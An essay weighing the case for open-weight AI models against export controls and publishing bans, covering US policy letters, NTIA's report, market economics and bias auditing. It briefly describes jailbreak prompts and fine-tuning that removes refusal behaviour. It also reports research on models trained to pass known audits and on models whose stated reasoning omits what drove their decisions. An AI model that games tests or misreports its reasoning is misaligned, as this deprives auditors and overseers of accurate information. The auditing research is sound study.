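# The Case for Open AI Models and Against Secrecy Requirements and Export Controls on Model Weights

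## What is an open AI model, and what is the dispute about?

An open AI model is one whose developer publishes enough of it for other people to run, study and change it on their own computers. Most of the strongest American models are closed, meaning their developers keep them on company servers and sell access. The difference became a political issue in the United States in 2023, when officials began to consider legal limits on publishing powerful models or sending them abroad. Civil liberties groups, research institutes and academics have opposed broad limits, and much of the technology industry joined them in 2026. Opponents argue that open models spread innovation and competition, let outsiders check AI for discrimination, and make AI safer because more people can look for faults. Supporters of limits reply that a published model also reaches criminals and hostile governments, and that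 nobody can take it back.

### Weights, training and hosted access

A model such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT turns an input, such as a question, into an output by doing a very large amount of arithmetic. The model's architecture is the layout of the calculation, and its weights are the numbers used in it. Together they make up the working model. Software sets the weights automatically during training. It feeds the model examples, compares the model's output with the output the developer wants, and adjusts the weights to bring the next output a little closer. For a language model, the examples are text, cut into trillions of small pieces called tokens. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was the largest open-weight model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Training at that scale takes enormous computing power, but the result is a set of files, and anyone who has these files and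 the code to run them has the model.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A user might fine-tune a model on text in a language that its developer neglected. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. People can also modify models without new data. They can shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, remove some of the weights, or merge several models into one. This ease of modification also helps people with bad intentions, because a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in its weights and further training can remove it.

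A developer who keeps a model's weights private can still let the public use the model. Customers type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's machines send back the answers. This is hosted access, and a model that the public can reach only this way is a closed model. The developer can monitor use, filter requests, block a customer or withdraw the model overnight. These controls don't always work, because users share "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and some developers sell fine-tuning through the API, which a customer can use to undermine the safeguards. But the developer has a chance to respond, for instance by screening the data that customers submit.

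An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download and run, often without the training data. NTIA identified three consequences. First, outsiders can adapt the model in ways the developer never planned. Second, the developer can no longer control or monitor users, and taking the files off a hosting site does little once people have copies. (The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.) Third, users can run the model on machines they own or rent, so a bank or a clinic can use it without showing its data to the developer. Running a very large model usually means renting space in a commercial data centre, to which the authorities can send a takedown request.

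### Degrees of release

Weights are only one part of a model. In February 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society to work out what "open" should mean in AI. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, sort the parts of a model into datasets, code and weights, and subdivide each. Code, for example, includes the programs that clean the data, train the model, test it and run it. A developer can publish any of these parts and hold back the rest, which is one reason terms borrowed from software fit models badly. A programmer who has the source code of open-source software can inspect and rebuild the program, but it is unclear what the equivalent of source code would be for a model.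 Basdevant and colleagues ask whether it is the training data or the weights, since the weights are what people usually modify.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that approves software licences as open source, published version 1.0 of its definition of open source AI in 2024. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*, the definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. In its guide to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative asks developers for the code, data and parameters (weights) under legal terms that it approves. Data caused the most trouble, because developers often train on material they have no right to pass on. The Initiative therefore asks only for the training data that a developer can legally share.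 For the rest, according to the technology news site The Decoder, the developer must give enough detail for a "skilled person" to build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data.

Few well-known models meet the definition of open-source AI. OSPO Alliance's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2025) lists Pythia, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, among its examples. Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral do not meet the definition, although anyone can download their weights.

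The G7 governments have since tried to standardise the terms. On 29 May 2026, their digital ministers met in Paris and approved a nonbinding "Vision on AI openness" with four grades, which the Open Source Initiative (2026) helped to draft over three months. The "Open Weights" grade is reserved for models under a licence that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution without restriction. Models whose licences limit commercial use, geography or purpose fall into a lower grade, "Weights Available". The document is stricter about data than the Initiative's own definition, since a developer may withhold training data from an "Open Source AI" release only if sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The table adds the two forms of access that fall short of the G7's lowest grade.

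| Degree of release | What the developer gives out | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access (closed model) | Answers, through a website or API | Use the model and test it from outside, on the developer's terms |
| Access for vetted researchers | Weights or internal workings, to chosen people | Inspect the model, but not pass it on |
| Weights Available | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence with limits on use | Run, inspect and fine-tune the model privately, within the licence |
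| Open Weights | The same, under an open-source licence | Do all of that for any purpose, and redistribute the result |
| Open Source AI | Also the training code, and the training data or a full description of it | Retrace how the developer made the model and build something equivalent |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Also the full training data | Search the data itself and, with enough money, repeat the training |

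In the American debate, "open-weight model" has a looser meaning than the G7's and generally covers any model whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence. This looser meaning is more useful for assessing risk, because people can ignore a licence, and NTIA observed that licence terms about acceptable use can be hard to enforce. Finer distinctions between degrees of openness matter more when assessing benefits. For example, a researcher who wants to know why a model treats two groups of people differently can learn a good deal from the weights, but may need the training data to find the cause.

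Basdevant and colleagues also distinguish a model from a finished product. A company can build a closed service on open weights, adding its own content filters and user interface. Someone who downloads only the weights does not get the filters or other safety measures built into the service. A model that is free to download can also be expensive to adapt. Running and fine-tuning large models requires specialised chips, which can leave much of the practical power with organisations that already have money.

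### The restrictions in dispute

At least five policies for restricting open models are under discussion, and they would affect different people. Both sides of the dispute often speak of them as if they were one policy.

- An export licence for weights. The developer needs the government's permission before the weights go to a foreign country or a foreign person.
- A ban on publishing weights. Nobody may post them for general download, at home or abroad, though the developer may still sell hosted access.
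- Government approval before release. An agency examines a model first and can refuse or delay it. This could apply to closed models as well as open ones, and a milder version would let the developer widen access in stages.
- A duty to keep weights secret. The law forbids the developer to disclose the weights and may oblige it to guard them against theft. Wider secrecy requirements also cover research findings, or the government's own decisions about a model.
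- A bar on using foreign open models. This falls on the user and leaves the publisher alone. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees urged such a bar for Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

An export licence rule with no exception for published material would work as a ban on publishing weights, because posting them on a public website sends them to every country at once. Export controls can also reach closed models. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend two models, as Outlook India's *G7 Turns Focus to AI Sovereignty* recounts, concerned closed models that customers used through hosted access. A licence rule that comes after publication can prevent little, although Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce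 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work then if they apply at the right chokepoints.

The distinctions matter because an argument against one restriction may not apply to another. For example, free speech is an obvious objection to a ban on publishing weights, but a much weaker objection to a rule about which software federal agencies may install. Someone can also oppose every limit on publication and still want companies to secure the weights they choose not to publish.

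### The joint letter of March 2024

An executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 prompted the first joint statement. The order directed the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. The order defined one as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be changed to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

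In the Federal Register's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, asked the public nine questions, most with several parts. It asked what "widely available" should mean, and whether the threshold should be 10,000 holders or a million. It requested estimates of how long an open model takes to match a closed one, and comparisons of the risks and benefits of the two. It asked whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, and what security or legal measures could reliably keep weights from spreading. It also asked about hosting sites such as Hugging Face, including whether they should host models that fail safety standards, and about the order's main criterion, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations used in training.

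Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handled export controls. It had proposed no rule for models, but its head, Alan Estevez, said at a public event in December 2023 that a team was working on what to do about large language models. On 25 March 2024, two days before NTIA's deadline, 23 organisations and 24 academics wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They were responding to NTIA's consultation and also trying to influence any export rule before it was proposed.

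Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, drafted the letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), according to Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The signatories were an unusual mix, with the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Electronic Frontier Foundation alongside the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. The academics who signed included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the legal scholar Mark Lemley and the computer scientists Percy Liang, Dawn Song and Arvind Narayanan.

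They agreed on three points. The first was that open models bring large benefits, which policy should sustain and expand. As evidence, they pointed to open-source software, citing one estimate that it is worth more than $8 trillion and another that 96% of commercial software contains some. They expected similar gains from open models in innovation, competition and research; civil and human rights; and safety and security. The second was that policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk a published model adds beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible. They also asked for better measures of danger than the computing power used in training.

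Their third point was that the government should consider many possible responses to a well-defined risk and fit the response to the harm. They thought enforcing existing law on civil rights or unfair trade would work better than broad restrictions on general-purpose software. They objected in particular to broad export controls on weights, which they expected to be impractical, to do economic damage, and perhaps to violate the constitutional protection of scientific speech. Their main concession was "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial", and they accepted that it may make the risks from AI worse in some situations. They did not say which situations, or what evidence would persuade them that a particular model should stay closed.

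Their requests were mostly about procedure. They wanted a chance to comment on any proposed export controls, more research funding for open approaches, and better standards for testing and releasing open models. They also wanted the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to have a say in any decision, alongside the national security agencies, so they sent copies to the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the National Science Foundation, among others.

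Two features of the letter weaken it as evidence. The numbers in its first point describe ordinary software, and may not apply equally to AI models. The signatories also never defined "open model". Some of the benefits they list require only the weights, such as letting an auditor examine a model's internal workings or a small firm fine-tune it. Reproducible research, which they also list, requires the training code and data too, and most open-weight models are released without them. A coalition this broad may have found it easier to agree on "openness" in general than on how much developers should release.

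### What NTIA recommended

NTIA counted 332 comments. The Open Source Initiative summarised about thirty that it found compelling, so its summary is a good guide to the range of support but not to the balance of opinion. Some groups that valued openness still wanted rules. The Partnership on AI, which had signed the joint letter, said that all foundation models, open or closed, need measures to reduce risk. The Future Society, a policy non-profit, asked for official risk categories and thresholds but warned that overly strict policies could concentrate the market. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told NTIA to be wary when AI companies that would gain from less competition make claims about the dangers of open models.

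In the report, published on 30 July 2024, NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out ever needing them. It proposed that the government collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a risk crossed them. Possible actions ranged from limits on dangerous materials to a ban on publishing certain weights.

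An appendix to the report shows how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. In the example, if someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with supplies that no law restricts, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. NTIA used the example to illustrate the method and did not claim that any model had reached the threshold.

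Much depends on the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best before an ability appears in published weights, so officials can study closed models as an early warning. If the runway is short, they have little time to act on what they see. NTIA acknowledged that most research uses models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. It also admitted that the US government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

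New America's Open Technology Institute, another signatory of the joint letter, welcomed the report the same day in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). NTIA had adopted the test of marginal risk and declined to recommend restrictions, which was most of what the letter's signatories wanted. But it had also made the outcome depend on the abilities of future models, so someone who thinks models have since become dangerous enough can accept all of NTIA's reasoning and still favour restrictions today.

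### The industry letter of July 2026

Two years later, a group of companies took up the argument. On 24 July 2026 they published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to US policymakers that Microsoft hosts on its website. Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as the coalition's leaders. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X, when there was talk in Washington of banning Chinese open-weight models, as Fortune reported. AI News (2026) reported about two dozen signatories on the first version. The software developer Simon Willison counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and a later version has roughly 270, including Amazon, Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI.

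Of the 23 organisations from 2024, only Mozilla and EleutherAI are on the 2026 list. No academics signed as individuals, and the civil rights groups, digital rights groups, library groups and think tanks are missing. Their absence doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed, since the organisers were mainly gathering companies. The Open Source Initiative's summary of the 2024 consultation covers twelve companies that had written to NTIA in favour of open models or against hasty limits on them. All of them except Stability AI signed in 2026.

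The companies gave different reasons from the 2024 signatories, writing mainly as sellers and buyers of technology. They say open weights let a business choose the right model for each job at a lower price, avoid depending on one supplier, and keep control of its own data. Their letter has a full paragraph on competition, which took up part of one bullet point in 2024. It refers to national leadership from the title onwards, but does not mention civil rights, free speech, China or export controls. The companies also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, and ask lawmakers to deal with unlawful copying through narrow rules. The 2024 signatories had not raised distillation, but by 2026 it was a central issue because US officials were accusing Chinese developers of using it to steal from American laboratories.

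The companies are more specific about risk than the civil society groups were. They grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the original developer loses control of them and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see. They want government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared datasets and testing tools.

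Many of the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, cloud companies rent those chips out, and many smaller firms build products on weights they did not pay to train. Some of those weights are Chinese. The food delivery company DoorDash, a signatory, routes some internal tasks through Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. These interests are a reason to give the number of signatories less weight than the evidence they offer, though they don't make the argument wrong. Other signatories, including OpenAI and Google, could lose out to cheap open competitors.

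Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it appeared, the company published its own position, which Willison summarises. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than America's and that people might misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

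## Do open models spread innovation and competition?

A developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more training a leading model before it has any customers. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists how closed developers earn this money back: per-token fees, subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT Plus, and charges for fine-tuning. This income depends on the developer controlling who may run the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control, and the economic case for open models is about what other people can then do with them.

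### How free weights could lower prices and barriers

Most directly, open models save newcomers the cost of training their own. A start-up that wants to sell a tool for drafting insurance letters can download a capable model and spend its money on the product. Open models are much less help to a company that wants to train a rival model.

Anyone with enough chips can host an open model, whereas only a closed model's developer and its chosen partners can sell access to it. Competition among hosts should therefore push the price of using an open model towards the cost of computing. Nagle and Yue studied this in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to dozens of hosting companies. Sixteen hosts there offered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five outlets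 sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. In summer 2025 the average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Nagle and Yue credit competition for most of the gap, but their evidence is only suggestive. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the study had no data on what closed models cost to run.

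Users can also fine-tune an open model as they like, whereas the developer of a closed model sets the terms for fine-tuning it. Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility", according to Uren (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

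Finally, a customer who dislikes one host's prices or service can take the same model to another host or run it in-house. Customers of closed models saw why this option matters in June 2026, when a US export control order made two Anthropic models unavailable for about 20 days (Shrivastava, 2026, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*). Even with open weights, switching to a different model takes work, because companies adapt their prompts and workflows to the one they use.

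People who never use an open model may benefit too, because a closed developer can't easily charge high prices when a model of similar quality is free. Mozilla estimates that performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. It gives much of the credit to Meta's Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek, whose releases in 2024 it says forced competitors to respond. The timing fits, but better chips and more efficient models would also have cut prices, and we can't separate these causes from the trend alone.

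### The $8.8 trillion estimate

The 2024 joint letter's figure of more than $8 trillion for the value of open-source software comes from *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School. Free software has no price, so they estimated what it would cost to replace. One dataset, from companies that scan commercial software for open-source components, covered tens of thousands of firms. The other came from scans of nearly nine million websites.

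For each widely used package, the researchers counted the lines of code, estimated the hours a programmer would need to write them, and multiplied by wages. The supply-side value, which is the cost of writing every package once, came to about $4.2 billion, or between $1.2 billion and $6.2 billion depending on the assumptions. For the demand-side value, they imagined a world without open-source software in which every firm had to write its own copy of each package it used. That total is $8.8 trillion, with a range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. It is about 2,100 times the supply-side value because it counts the cost of each package once for every firm that uses it.

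Nearly all of the $8.8 trillion therefore depends on the assumption that every firm would rebuild the software alone. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objected that in practice some company would write each missing package once and sell it. An appendix to the working paper estimates the value on that basis at $177 million. That looks too low, because it is a small fraction of what the same paper says the code would cost to write. Whitacre also disputed the popular claim that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source. The researchers got this figure by adding the $8.8 trillion to the $3.4 trillion that firms spent in 2020, so it also assumes that every firm would rebuild the software alone.

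The Open Source Initiative used both numbers in July 2026 to argue against restricting Chinese open-weight models. Its *Openness Made All of This Possible* points out that developers train and run closed models on open-source software too. That is true, but a ban on publishing weights would leave this software available, so the software's value doesn't measure the harm a ban would do.

Estimates of the value of open-source software are also a poor guide to the value of open weights. If open models disappeared, few firms would train their own, and most would buy hosted access to a closed model, perhaps a cheap one. Software usually costs little to run once written, but a large model needs expensive chips for every answer, so free weights remove only part of the cost. Volunteers can keep software useful for decades, whereas a model may fall behind within months, and its replacement has to come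 from someone who can pay for another training run. Nagle and Yue found that every heavily used model in their data, open or closed, came from a company.

They also made a similar calculation for models. They estimated that users of open models would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year more in total if they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. This leaves out fine-tuning, research that builds on open models, and any pressure open models put on closed models' prices, so the full value is probably larger, perhaps much larger. But the estimate is thousands of times smaller than $8.8 trillion.

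The same study produced a more widely cited figure, $24.8 billion, for what users could have saved in 2025 by switching to open models. For each week, Nagle and Yue identified closed models that an open model beat on both price and test scores, then simulated moving all of their traffic to open models. I would be wary of assuming that users could easily have saved this much.

Nagle and Yue acknowledge that the simulation does not count legal accountability, reliability or the country a model comes from, any of which may matter to buyers. Buyers could also get some of the saving from newer, cheaper closed models.

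### How much people use open models

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), wrote that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money. Both figures come from Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report, published in July 2026, but they cover different periods. The one-third figure is open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025, according to Shrivastava. The 4% figure covers May to September 2025, when their share of tokens was about a fifth. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report and correctly pairs the 4% with 20%.

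"The world's AI work" is also an exaggeration. OpenRouter handles about 1% of global spending on running models, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that its users are more willing than most to use open ones. But its records leave out every open model that a company runs on its own machines.

The price gap is enough to explain open models' small share of revenue. If they handle a fifth of the tokens at a sixth of the price of closed ones, they collect 4% of the revenue. Krikorian instead blames closed developers for making their products hard to leave. Low revenue follows from the competition argument, but it leaves open who will pay to train the next model.

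Use of open models has grown quickly since then. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter usage in March 2026 to more than half by July. These figures count tokens, and open models do many long coding and agent jobs, which use a lot of tokens. Closed developers still lead by number of requests in Mozilla's data, with Google alone at 28.7%.

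Closed models also keep a lead on harder tasks. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, puts the average gap on leading tests at 3.3 percentage points, but notes that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of AI agents, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%. Open models take more effort to deploy too. In Mozilla's survey, 51% of organisations adopting open models had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The difference comes mainly from larger firms. Among companies with 2 to 50 employees, the rates were almost equal, at 53% for open models and 54% for closed ones, which mildly supports the claim that open models help small firms compete.

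### The House report on Chinese models

Some of the best evidence that open models are competitive comes from a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in the American economy, published on 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). It found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers wanted. The committees' Republican chairmen regard this as a danger and want Americans to use fewer of these models, so they had little reason to overstate the models' merits.

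According to Uren, the report says that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. It also says that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, though in 2025 Nagle and Yue found an average gap of about eight times.

The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere using documents, written answers and briefings. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. All three said they chose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. DoorDash said it treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks the files before use, so using the cheap models takes some extra work. Evidence from three known users of Chinese models can help explain why companies adopt them, but it can't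 show how typical these three companies are.

Free weights helped the young company Anysphere, which makes Cursor, to compete, but it didn't stay independent. It built on Kimi K2.5, so it could sell a model of its own without paying to train one from scratch. In August 2026 SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor at an implied value of $60 billion, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports. Cursor has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

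### What one task costs

Suppose a company wants a model to answer customer emails, and each email takes 2,000 tokens of input and 500 tokens of output. In November 2025 GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Nagle and Yue. Each email therefore costs $0.0025 for input and $0.005 for output, or $0.0075 in total.

The House report gives no price for self-hosting, so the figures for it here are invented for illustration. In this example, a suitable machine costs $15,000 a month to rent and part of an engineer's time costs $6,000. The machine can answer up to 10 million emails a month, so the company pays $21,000 a month for any volume up to that limit, and self-hosting becomes cheaper than GPT-5 above 2.8 million emails a month. The last column assumes that the company instead buys access to an open model from a competing host at 12% of GPT-5's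 price, roughly the average ratio of open to closed prices in Nagle and Yue's data.

| Emails a month | Closed model, hosted | Open model, self-hosted | Open model, bought from a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $750 | $21,000 | $90 |
| 1 million | $7,500 | $21,000 | $900 |
| 10 million | $75,000 | $21,000 | $9,000 |

On these assumptions, self-hosting is never cheaper than buying from a host, because a host can keep its machines busy with many customers. A company that self-hosts would be paying for privacy and control. Most of the saving comes from competition between hosts, which requires published weights but not that every user own a computer to run the model.

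The comparison also assumes that both models do the job equally well with the same number of tokens. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the test scores for Moonshot's newer model came from running it at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than its closed rivals. If an open model needs four times as many tokens, an eightfold price advantage shrinks to twofold.

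### Does openness entrench large firms?

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that openness can spread the use of AI without shifting power over it, and can even strengthen the companies it is supposed to challenge. Building and running AI takes data, skilled labour, development tools and, above all, computing power, and a few large companies control much of this. Publishing weights doesn't give outsiders any of these resources. Outsiders who adapt a company's open model improve it for free and get used to its tools, and many of them rent computers from the same few cloud providers.

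Moonshot's experience partly supports the claim that open models spread competition. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Scientific American reported. Publishing the weights let other companies serve those customers, but only if they had enough chips.

Public funding is one possible answer. In September 2025 the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released Apertus, a model with open weights, open training code and documented training data. Apertus shows that a public institution can train a useful model and publish far more of it than most companies do. But training it required a national supercomputer, and its largest version has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

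The critique is weaker for hosting. Sixteen companies compete to serve DeepSeek-V3, including specialists such as Together AI as well as giants. Money also seems to be less of a barrier to training than it was. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that Chinese laboratories have raised far less capital than their American rivals and still come close to them, though catching up is cheaper than leading.

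Krikorian instead sees the problem in the "harness", the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and actions. If a large developer controls the harness, customers may find it hard to leave even when the model inside is interchangeable. Mozilla's report describes a third-party harness that beat a laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test, but the laboratory overtook it within two months by tailoring its harness to its newest model.

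Keeping weights closed would not fix any of this. The same companies would still own the chips and data centres, and customers would have fewer sellers of models to choose from. Widder, West and Whittaker give good reasons to doubt that openness is enough to spread power, but that doesn't mean restrictions would spread it better.

### Do free models undercut investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, responded to Kimi K3 by calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". The argument is that the price pressure advocates welcome also slows AI development. If a free model is nearly as good, a closed developer has to charge less, which leaves less profit to spend on the next model and makes investors less willing to fund it. Ball thinks a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public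 good.

Lambert accepts that open models reduce the closed laboratories' margins and slow their investment, but considers this good for society because more businesses can use and adapt AI, fewer companies hold power over it, and everyone has more time to deal with new capabilities. People who worry that AI is advancing too fast could see Ball's argument as a reason to support open models.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, rejects Ball's argument, citing Linux. This free operating system copied many functions of Windows and became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, while companies made their money on other products. Stout also argues that Ball's position is inconsistent, because customers will keep paying for the best models if they are far ahead and valuable, and if customers won't pay, the lead wasn't worth the price.

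The 2025 data supports Stout, since closed models took about 96% of OpenRouter's revenue despite much cheaper competition. But a developer's lead has to last long enough to recover the cost of training. Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on a test of graduate-level science in early 2024, and 13 weeks in early 2025. Lambert estimates that Kimi K3 lags by perhaps three to five months, and Mowshowitz estimates about six. Ball's worry becomes more serious as the lag shortens, and it would apply to cheap closed competitors too.

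The Linux comparison also leaves out where the open models' abilities come from, which matters more to Ball's argument than the talk of communism does. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. If open developers rely heavily on copying, they are undercutting the investment they depend on, and their own progress would slow as that investment fell. Lambert thinks distillation played at most a small part in K3, in which case open developers could keep advancing even if American investment fell.

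A related complaint is that China gives models away to make other countries dependent and will charge for them later. The House committees say this "monetization phase" has begun. Stout doubts that it can work, because a lab can hardly raise the price of weights it has already given away. But the lab could keep its next model closed and hope that customers switch to it. How much it could then charge would depend on how good rival models are, and customers could keep using the old weights.

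### Who stands to gain

Companies that sell closed models would benefit if the government removed their free competitors. When the Trump administration was considering restrictions in July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that leading American AI executives were warning about Chinese models. The Open Source Initiative accused "incumbents" of advocating restrictions that would leave them to set the prices. That accusation does not fit the public record neatly, since OpenAI later signed the industry letter and Anthropic says it has never sought a ban.

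Supporters of open models have as much at stake. Hugging Face (2026) names Nvidia, whose chips run open models, as the strongest contributor among the big technology companies creating new repositories on its site. Andreessen Horowitz signed the industry letter and has invested in OpenRouter. Mozilla's report says that power is moving to the harness, and Mozilla is expanding into harnesses, according to Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report* (2026).

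The research also has sponsors with a stake in its findings. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, sponsored the Harvard estimate, and Meta commissioned the foundation's review of open AI's economic effects, which *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) presents. Nagle, who lists the foundation as an affiliation, also co-wrote the Harvard paper and the OpenRouter study. Mozilla's figures for revenue share and possible savings match those in the OpenRouter study. So several seemingly independent figures in favor of open models come from one researcher's work, although that work also includes the modest estimate of what open models save users today.

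## Do open models help protect civil rights?

The civil rights case for open models mostly concerns people affected by AI decisions, such as job applicants and borrowers. The joint letter of March 2024, which the Open Source Initiative signed and hosts, argued that open models let regulators, researchers and journalists check how AI treats different demographic groups. It also said they would help outsiders build services for communities that large firms neglect. A related claim is that people who run a model on their own machines can keep private data away from AI companies. The claim about auditing has by far the strongest evidence, though auditors can learn a lot without published weights.

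### What weights add to an audit

Outside auditors of closed models have mostly asked the models questions and studied the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the limits of this method. Nobody can try every input, so auditors must guess which questions will expose a fault. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain a decision is little help, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the decision.

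White-box access, or access to a model's weights and internal workings, allows more thorough tests. An auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes it much faster to find inputs that cause failures. Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that the developer's training only suppressed. An auditor can also study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If nothing in the activations distinguishes users who say they are liberal from users who say they are conservative, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample answers. They acknowledge that methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

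### Auditing a hiring tool

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how language models screen job applicants. They took about 110 real résumés from IT workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They asked each model whether to interview the applicant and told it not to discriminate. Since the résumés were otherwise identical, any gap in interview rates had to come from the names. In this simple version, the gaps were close to zero.

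The gaps grew when the researchers added realistic details about the employer. With material from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. The researchers also read Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either. They needed only hosted access to the models for this work.

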